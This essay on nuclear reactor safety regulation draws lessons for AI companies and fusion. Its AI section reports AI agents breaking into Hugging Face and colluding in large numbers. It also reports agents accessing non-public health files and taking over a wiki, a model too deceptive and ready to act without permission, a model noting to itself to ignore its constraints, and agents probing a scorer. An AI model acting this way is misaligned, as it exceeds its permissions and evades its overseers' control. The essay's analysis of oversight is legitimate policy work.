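In 1957, a US government laboratory made the first official estimate of how bad a reactor accident could be. It calculated that one could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) replied that the probability was "exceedingly low", but admitted that nobody knew the figure. AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, but they lacked the data and methods to show it until the late 1960s, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

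The study they commissioned, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took three years. Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and thought their probabilities could be up to five times too high or too low. They expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. They estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would soon kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. They admitted that they could not prove they had included every kind of accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

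A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which contained these figures. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island restored the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The accident involved both a small leak and human error, and it did little harm outside the plant, as the study had predicted for a typical meltdown.

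The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so one core melt would match the forecast. Five cores have suffered severe damage, not counting a few smaller, partial melts, but three of the five melted at Fukushima for the same reason, so it is fairer to count three accidents. If accidents happened at random at the forecast rate, the probability of three or more would be about 8 percent, which raises doubts about the forecast but doesn't refute it. Three accidents give a 95 percent range of one in 2,300 to one in 32,000 reactor-years, which includes the forecast.

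The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors. These have had one serious core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the forecast rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one was about 22 percent. This record is enough to rule out a claim that melts happen only once in a million reactor-years across all existing plants, but it has too few events to show whether the true rate in 1975 was one in 20,000 or one in 5,000. It is also little help in judging a new design. EDF Energy calculated a core damage frequency of about one in 1.4 million per year for its planned British reactor, leaving out earthquakes, and nobody will run enough of these reactors to check that directly.

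*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) also tested forecasts of large radioactive releases. The highest rate it found typical of plant assessments implied 0.1 such releases in the whole history of nuclear power, but it counted two to four. If that rate were right, the chance of two or more would be about one in 200. But one of the releases was at Chernobyl, which had a different kind of reactor from those the forecasts covered. Without Chernobyl, the test is whether the same rate could explain one or more accidents like Fukushima, and the chance of that is about 10 percent, so this evidence against the forecasts is also weaker than it looks.

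To get more data, Sornette and colleagues used a list of 99 nuclear incidents that had caused deaths or more than $50,000 of damage. The probability that an incident costs at least S follows the formula

Pr(loss ≥ S) = C / S^0.7

where C is a constant. Losses ten times as large are therefore only about five times as rare, and a few disasters account for most of the total cost. They found that risk assessments had underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Incidents became roughly 70 percent less common after Chernobyl, but the share that grew into very costly ones showed no significant change. This suggests that the industry became much better at preventing trouble but not at containing it.

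The list came from archives and press reports, which may miss many small incidents and so make large ones look relatively more common. Better data would help, but *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a later statistical study, criticizes the IAEA for not publishing a historical database of the incidents it rates. Sornette and colleagues also found that assessments usually treated each reactor separately and assumed a good safety culture, and neither assumption held at Fukushima.

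### Inspectors and event reports

The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. It began doing so in 1978, and Three Mile Island sped up the programme. By 1981 every operating site had an inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each plant now has at least two. They visit the control room, watch tests and repairs, check that the operator has fixed known problems and hear concerns from staff. The NRC discourages them from socialising with plant employees and moves them after at most seven years, because inspectors who live in the same town for too long may become too friendly with the people they inspect.

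Operators must also report their own problems. They must tell the NRC about an emergency within an hour and about less urgent events within four or eight hours. For many events, they must also send a written report within 60 days explaining the causes and how they will address them. The NRC publishes these reports so that operators can learn from near misses at other plants, as Three Mile Island's operators might have done in 1977.

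### Why operators policed one another

In 1979, the industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to each American plant about every two years. It keeps its findings confidential, which makes people more willing to speak openly. But its president has read out the ratings to the companies' assembled chief executives, and plants with poor ratings may also pay more for insurance.

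The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because that was how the industry saw itself. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them and lead to expensive new rules for everyone, so each utility had good reason to care whether the others were careless. Utilities also had little to lose by sharing what they knew, because they hardly competed at the time. Most were regional monopolies whose prices the state set.

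The law also gave operators a financial reason to prevent accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what they must pay after an accident. Operators now carry about $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do if that isn't enough. The limit protects companies from the full cost of the worst accidents, which weakens their reason to prevent them. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost more than 20 trillion yen, over ten times the American pool. But the shared contributions make each company pay for the others' mistakes, so each has a reason to want the others to run their reactors safely.

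Rees concluded that INPO's peer pressure worked partly because of the threat that the NRC would step in. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning letter to the owner's board, and the owner's top executives left.

In 1989, after Chernobyl, operators founded an international counterpart to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It also sends peer review teams and keeps their reports confidential. WANO has less power over its members than INPO has over American companies, because WANO's members answer to different regulators and do not share an insurance pool. TEPCO was a member and still left its generators exposed to flooding.

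Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors fell from several a year per reactor around 1980 to fewer than one. It is hard to tell how much of this drop was due to INPO, because the NRC's rules, better equipment and growing experience all helped at the same time.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that better organisation could not prevent every accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he described two properties of dangerous systems. In a "complex" system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately understand. In a "tightly coupled" system, each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He put nuclear power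 in this group and recommended abandoning it.

Perrow's argument also applies to safety equipment, because every addition creates new ways for parts to interact. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also argued that complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow orders exactly, and he doubted that an organisation could do both.

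Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations do both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which had few serious accidents despite great danger. On a carrier, officers give the orders during routine work, but when many aircraft are landing, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. These "high reliability organisations" trained constantly and encouraged people to report their own mistakes.

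This shows that Perrow's dilemma is less strict than he thought, but it does not refute him. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that others with the same habits would avoid accidents. Perrow's claim is also hard to test, because he can answer any long period without a disaster by saying one is still to come.

The three accidents give Perrow's theory mixed support. Three Mile Island fits it well, although an earlier incident at Davis-Besse had provided a warning. At Chernobyl and Fukushima, specialists knew about the decisive weakness years in advance, and their organisations failed to act on it. Those failures are a reason to work on reporting and independent regulators, even if Perrow is right about the remaining risk.

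### Did regulation make nuclear power too expensive?

Coal and gas kill far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Our World in Data, a research publication, estimates about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear. The nuclear figure uses a low estimate of deaths from Chernobyl, but even 60,000 deaths, spread over the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have produced, would add only 0.6 per terawatt-hour. Critics of the NRC conclude that if strict rules led utilities to burn coal instead, those rules caused deaths.

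In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney blames the high cost of nuclear power on the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". He argues that if what is reasonable depends on what a plant can afford, any saving gives regulators a reason to demand more protection, so nuclear power can never become much cheaper than its competitors. American nuclear costs did rise steeply in the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators changed the rules while plants were under construction.

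Others reply that regulation is only part of the explanation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that much of the rise in American construction costs came from growing spending on engineering and supervision and from falling productivity on building sites. The most recent large American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, took nearly four years to license and then about ten to build. Critics can answer that some of the supervision exists to satisfy regulators. The low death rate may also be a result of strict rules, so it isn't evidence that weaker ones would have been just as safe. The comparison with coal is still a good argument for regulating coal more strictly, and for asking whether each nuclear rule prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

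### The NRC since 2025

The American government now largely sides with the critics. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to speed up licensing and cut its costs. In May 2025, President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which requires a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules and a decision on new reactors within 18 months (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026).

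In March 2026, the NRC adopted Part 53, an optional licensing route that makes more use of probabilistic risk assessment. Such assessments mostly supplement fixed requirements under the older rules, but under Part 53 they become central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and how to plan for emergencies (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). This suits reactors that don't resemble existing ones, but it also means relying more on calculations for designs with little operating history, where it would be hardest to notice that the calculations had missed a shared cause of several failures.

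The order also required the NRC to reconsider how it regulates low doses of radiation. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency proposed in July to drop the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", but it kept the linear no-threshold model because it found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is certainly safe.

The inspection changes affect plants that are already running. On 25 March, the commissioners voted for a smaller programme that keeps resident inspectors but, together with related measures, cuts routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. By 2028, plants will lead the mock attacks that test their security, and the NRC will only observe (American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline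 security programs* (2026)).

The agency has also lost staff. Its workforce fell from 2,957 to 2,477 between July 2024 and June 2026, according to a report by Congress's auditors cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that defends the reforms. Most of the people the auditors consulted were not worried about safety, but Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, was. He told senators in May that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and called the situation "an unsustainable dynamic", as reported in FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

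Critics worry more about independence. The White House can now review the NRC's safety rules, and Macfarlane told CNN that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. In November, the NRC issued a rule limiting its outside safety advisers to work required by law and "novel or noteworthy" issues. The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

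NRC officials defend the inspection cuts by pointing out that many inspections find few problems. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to an earlier version of this argument in Truthdig's *Nuclear Agency Weighs Reducing Inspections to Cut Costs*, saying it ignores how inspections cause good performance. The record fits both views. An NRC commissioner noted in a published vote that unplanned shutdowns and events that could have led to an accident had become rarer since 2000, while inspection hours stayed about the same. More inspection therefore cannot explain the improvement, but nobody has yet seen what happens with much less. Core melts are too rare to show within a few years whether the cuts make reactors less safe, so the NRC will have to watch for an increase in these smaller events, with fewer inspection hours to find them.

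## Which reactor safety rules would work for AI companies?

An American reactor operator must convince a regulator that its plant is safe, let inspectors in, report mishaps and help pay for other companies' accidents. AI companies adopted voluntary versions of several of these practices in the second half of 2026, after agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The most immediate obstacle to copying reactor rules is legal, though some others are technical. No American agency licenses the training of AI models, so a company can drop any of these practices when it chooses.

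### Proof before operation

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whoever writes a safety case starts with a claim, such as that a reactor's core will melt less than once in 100,000 years, and breaks it into smaller claims about pumps, generators and operators. Test results, maintenance records and calculations support each smaller claim. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can point to the step they reject.

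Nuclear licensing requires this argument before a reactor operates. British law requires the operator to have a safety case, and the regulator can delay stages such as first fuel loading until it is satisfied. American applicants submit a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose, and the NRC decides whether to grant a licence. In both countries, the burden is on the operator to show that the plant is safe.

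In September 2026 OpenAI applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier run of this kind continues. It did not demand full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced its own safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or release.

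Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. The senior research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a priority alarm, training pauses automatically. The dissent resembles Toby Ord's suggestion that someone at Los Alamos should have made the best possible case against the first bomb test. But Ord also wanted a second group to repeat the analysis independently, and everyone with a veto here works for OpenAI. The guidelines also don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

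### What could the case contain?

A developer can offer evidence of how earlier models behaved in training, whether its own testers could break the containment, and how quickly alarms led to action. OpenAI can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A reactor engineer would recognise that kind of figure, but would also want the switch tested under realistic conditions, because the operators at Chernobyl trusted a shutdown button that failed.

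Clean test results prove less than they seem to. If an agent gets through n independent tests without misbehaving, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that

failure rate < 3 / n (approximately)

so 30,000 clean tests would show a rate below 1 in 10,000. A company that then ran the agent 10 million times could still see up to 1,000 failures. The formula also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. That is true of a pump, but AI models sometimes recognise a test, and OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often they do.

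Experience with one model is also an uncertain guide to the next. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission, according to press reports quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Testing caught those problems, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so they can't pool decades of data as reactor engineers can for similar pumps. Training also changes the model, so a safety case written at the start of a run no longer describes the model at the end.

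Layers of protection help less if they can fail together. A flood can disable two backup generators at once, and a capable model may likewise defeat several safeguards, because the skills that help it find a gap in its isolation could also help it avoid the monitors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, documented the Hugging Face intrusion. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Any safety case that treated those agents as independent risks would have been badly wrong.

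The largest gap is theoretical, because nobody can yet calculate what a model will do after another month of training.

### Evaluators inside the company

The NRC's resident inspectors are useful because they have access, expertise, independence from the operator and the backing of an agency that can order a shutdown. Evaluators at an AI company would need the same.

AI companies have started to give outside evaluators access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Nuclear inspectors can study a plant's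 design, so excluding the architecture is a real loss, though a leaked architecture could be worth a great deal to a competitor.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of groups but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

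The companies choose their own evaluators and do other business with some of them. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they review.

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The access may be similar, but bank inspectors report to an authority that can punish the bank. If METR found a serious danger and Anthropic refused to fix it, METR's main recourse would be to publish its findings.

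Illinois has gone beyond voluntary arrangements with SB 315, a law on auditing AI developers. Federal legislation could weaken such laws. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would override some state rules on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In return, the bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

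### Reporting in hours or in months

Reactor operators have between one and eight hours to alert the NRC to a serious event. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. If those dates are right, the government could do nothing about the breach for more than two months.

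Other incidents came out late. OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation cited in The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. NRC rules list the kinds of event that operators must report, so an operator cannot leave one out because a similar event has happened before. Ortega (2025), included in Hatz's review, recommends that AI developers likewise decide in advance which events to report.

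A short reporting deadline would not have been enough in the Hugging Face case. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A one-hour rule starts when the operator discovers the event, so AI companies would first need monitoring that detects such events quickly.

In September OpenAI set itself deadlines for telling the public about misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its models take against their developers' intentions. It allows six business days for a straightforward case and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*). Complex cases can take longer, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face case would have been one of them (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*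 (2026)).

Six business days compares well with the 60 days that reactor operators have to file a full written report. But OpenAI's scheme lacks the early call to an authority that could warn others. California's frontier AI law requires a report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, but it covers only a narrow class of critical incidents.

OpenAI also cautions that its reports do not show how often models misbehave. One report counts 27 cases in which an unreleased model wrote summaries that included instructions to itself to ignore its normal constraints. The rate could be high or tiny, depending on how many summaries the model wrote in total. The NRC can track unplanned shutdowns per reactor per year, and AI regulators would need a similar denominator to tell whether safety was improving.

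### Peer review without a regulator

INPO's peer reviews relied on the nuclear operators' common fate, the lack of competition between them and the threat that the NRC would step in.

AI companies' fates are now partly linked in the same way. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, and when Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development, OpenAI said it would rather work on rules for every company. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tried a form of peer review. They tested each other's public models, and each found weaknesses in the other's, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports. But the tests left out GPT-5, which was not yet available, and neither company inspected how the other trained its models.

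Competition makes deeper cooperation between AI companies difficult. A nuclear utility lost little by showing another how it maintained its pumps, but an AI company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. Agreements between rivals to slow down or hold back products may also break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) already offers companies advice on this legal problem. A law requiring the same precautions of every company would largely remove it.

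Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write rules for incident reports and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Most brokers have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI body would have no government oversight. Meta is likely not to join at first, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards (ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026)).

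Meta did sign the White House accord of 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A signatory that ignored its auditors would face no threat like the one the NRC posed to plants that ignored INPO. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but warned that a single company abandoning its promises could put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

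### Who would pay?

Nuclear liability laws often direct claims to the plant's operator, so victims do not have to prove which supplier made the faulty part. They also tend to require insurance and limit what the operator owes. Trout (2024), also included in Hatz's review, examines these laws as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents. Such a scheme requires an identifiable operator and somebody who can afford to cover the losses.

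This approach best fits accidents during training, because one company builds the AI model, runs it and keeps the records. If a customer misuses a model, a court would have to divide the blame. If a developer releases the weights openly, thousands of people may be running copies, and there may be no operator able to pay.

Shared insurance might be the most useful part to borrow. If the accord's six signatories equally shared a pool as large as American reactor owners' $16 billion one, each would owe about $2.7 billion. That would give them a reason to care about one another's safety, which the accord doesn't give them. The sum would still be small compared with the worst outcomes that AI companies describe, and no company can compensate people for a catastrophe that destroys both it and its insurers. Liability can therefore encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents, but it can't replace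 rules against the worst ones.

Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they follow all the safety rules. Nuclear law offers some support. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent state-law damages over a worker's contamination with plutonium. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, cited the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for federal rules that override state ones. But he also wanted to preserve state liability law, as *Silkwood* did.

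### Is AI development like a reactor?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think the comparison with reactors should make people more afraid. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a reactor is hard to control because the reaction is fast, amplifies itself, and leaves only a narrow margin between normal running and disaster. They argue that a superintelligence would have all these properties and that its makers would understand it far less well than engineers understand fission.

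Nuclear reactors and AI development differ most in their safety margins. Delayed neutrons set a reactor's margin, so operators know how large it is and can measure how close they are to the limit. If AI development has a similar limit, beyond which systems improve their successors faster than people can follow, nobody knows where it is.

Amodei has proposed something to slow that process. A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It works more like delayed neutrons, because it lengthens the time between generations and leaves the growth in each generation unchanged. Suppose that a new model takes 30 days to build and makes AI research 1.5 times as productive. After a year, productivity has grown by a factor of

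1.5^(365 / days per generation)

if nothing else changes.

| Wait | Days per generation | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 139 times |
| 14 days, which Anthropic plans to try | 44 | 29 times |
| 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range | 105 | 4 times |

The figures are invented, but they show that a wait slows growth most when generations are short. If each model took 180 days to build, a 75-day wait would cut the growth only from 2.3 times to 1.8 times. A company or country could also ignore a waiting period, whereas physics delays neutrons in every reactor.

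### Can engineers analyse failures they have not imagined?

Fault trees and event trees start with a list of things that can go wrong. Critics doubt that anyone can write such a list for a system that may invent its own ways around a safeguard. thezvi raises this worry about OpenAI's guidelines, and doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports this objection. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercise's scorer worked, and a hazard list focused on malicious intent could easily have missed that.

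Reactor engineers have never had a complete list of possible failures either. Norman Rasmussen's team acknowledged this in 1975, and operators added to the list after each accident. AI companies are collecting failures quickly, most of them far short of a catastrophe, so for now they could learn the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method stops working at superintelligence. They believe humanity would get only one attempt, whereas after a reactor explodes, people elsewhere can do better next time (If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*).

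Others think regulators can adapt the methods. Judge and colleagues (2025), whom Hatz reviews, want a single outside body with deep technical expertise to follow a system through development, testing and deployment. Regulators would then rely less on a list of failures drawn up at the start, because they could revise it as the system changed. Where possible, developers would add formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. But such proofs work best for well-defined software, such as the code that isolates a model, and nobody knows how to specify good behaviour for the model itself.

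Wasil and colleagues (2024), also in Hatz's review, recommend "affirmative safety". Developers would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, as reactor operators do. A company that could not rule out a large risk would not be allowed to proceed, so developers would be responsible for dealing with the unknown failures. This approach also requires a way to measure the risk. In November OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

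Perplexity measures a model's ability and is a poor guide to its danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Estimates of how often a reactor's core will be damaged are uncertain too, but they measure the harm that the regulator wants to prevent.

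Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that serious harm was foreseeable and imminent. According to Baker Botts, the harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei's later proposals are closer to nuclear licensing. Companies would assess the risks before training, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

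There is a reasonable case for limiting such powers. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse an emergency shutdown power. This is a practical concern because the White House can now review the NRC's safety rules. An AI regulator that could refuse a training run would need more protection from political pressure than the NRC has today.

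## Should fusion power be regulated like fission power?

Reactor rules fit AI companies badly in places because the hazards differ. American and British authorities have reached a similar conclusion about fusion power plants, which are much more like fission reactors than AI companies are, and neither country will license them as reactors. These decisions also bear on the argument for mastering fission before fusion, because fusion looks less dangerous than fission in most respects.

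### The case for waiting

The mastery argument, applied to civil energy, is that people should solve fission's problems with waste, weapons and accidents before they build fusion plants. No well-known author seems to have argued this at length, but it has some merit, because many of the institutions that oversee fission would also oversee fusion. The United States has run commercial reactors since the 1950s and still has no permanent repository for their spent fuel. Inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Organisations like those that ignored warnings before Chernobyl and Fukushima could be careless with a fusion plant too.

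But most of these problems come from uranium and plutonium, which a fusion plant doesn't need. A country that spent decades improving emergency cooling and counting plutonium would learn little about handling tritium. Delaying fusion would also keep people dependent on fossil fuels and fission for longer. If fusion turns out to be affordable, replacing fission plants with fusion plants would be one way to deal with fission's dangers.

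A narrower version of the argument is still defensible. Before companies build many fusion plants, regulators should know where the waste will go, how operators will keep track of their tritium, and whether their own agencies are independent enough to refuse a licence.

### The hazards one by one

A fusion machine cannot have a runaway reaction, because the reaction stops if control is lost. Its structure still gives off some heat after shutdown, as the fuel that melted at Fukushima did, but the NRC does not expect this to require emergency cooling. The NRC cites a 1995 European safety study, but no operating record exists to check the study against.

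The risk from tritium is harder to dismiss. It is a form of hydrogen, so it can escape into the air and soak into metal. Commercial plants would have far more of it than regulators have dealt with at American fusion experiments.

| Facility or limit | Tritium |
|---|---|
| Amount above which an American applicant must assess releases beyond the site or write an emergency plan | 2 grams |
| Limit at the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, a past experiment at Princeton | 5 grams |
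| Commercial plants, as developers have described them to the NRC | about 500 to 1,000 grams |
| Expected maximum at ITER, an international experiment in France | 4,000 grams |

Even the developers' figures are unsettled. NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power*, written earlier in the rulemaking, gave an expected inventory of less than 100 grams.

Above the 2-gram limit, an applicant for a licence must either show that no accident would give anyone outside the site a dose of more than 10 millisieverts or submit an emergency plan, according to *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), a guide from the Clean Air Task Force, which works on energy policy. Under the linear no-threshold model, a dose of 10 millisieverts carries a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 2,000.

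Operators may not know exactly how much tritium they have. A fusion plant burns tritium, makes more of it and loses some into its own walls. American rules require an immediate report if 1 curie of tritium, about a tenth of a milligram, goes missing and could expose the public. Suppose a plant holds 100 grams, or about 1 million curies, and its operator can measure this to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is

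0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 curies

or 10,000 times the amount that the operator is supposed to report. Reprocessing plants have the same difficulty with plutonium. One state has already relaxed the limit for a licensee that could not account for such small quantities, and the NRC has asked the public whether to raise the federal one. A higher limit would be more realistic, but it would also let larger leaks and thefts go unreported, and tritium has uses in nuclear weapons.

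Radioactive metal and dust build up inside a fusion machine as it runs. Their radioactive isotopes depend on the alloys that developers use and the impurities in them. Developers have yet to choose or even invent some of these materials, so the waste is hard to plan for. A letter from Congress's Fusion Caucus (2023) listed "no high-level nuclear waste" among fusion's benefits. That is probably right, but some of fusion's waste may still be hard to deal with. American regulators sort low-level waste with tables based on the waste they expected in the early 1980s, and fusion plants could produce large amounts of isotopes that the tables leave out.

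In 2022, the NRC's outside safety advisers suggested revising the tables. The agency replied that it did not yet know which isotopes would matter most. It instead proposes requiring operators either to show that their waste fits an existing class or to send it to a site that has studied what would happen if somebody accidentally dug into the waste. That person's dose would have to stay below 5 millisieverts a year.

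The last hazard is misuse. A fusion plant normally contains no uranium or plutonium, so IAEA inspectors have no nuclear material to account for. But an operator could produce material for weapons by exposing nuclear material to the machine's neutrons. The NRC points out that this would legally bring the plant under IAEA safeguards automatically, but inspectors would first have to find out. The main international lists of nuclear exports leave out fusion machines, so selling one does not alert the IAEA as selling a fission reactor would. Occasional visits to confirm that a fusion plant contains no nuclear material would close much of this gap, and would cost little compared with safeguards at a reprocessing plant.

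### What regulators decided

In January 2023 the NRC's staff gave its commissioners three options for regulating fusion machines. The agency could regulate them much as it regulates fission reactors, or under its rules for "by-product material", which cover radioactive substances in equipment from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators. The staff recommended the third option, a hybrid in which written criteria would determine which rules applied to each machine.

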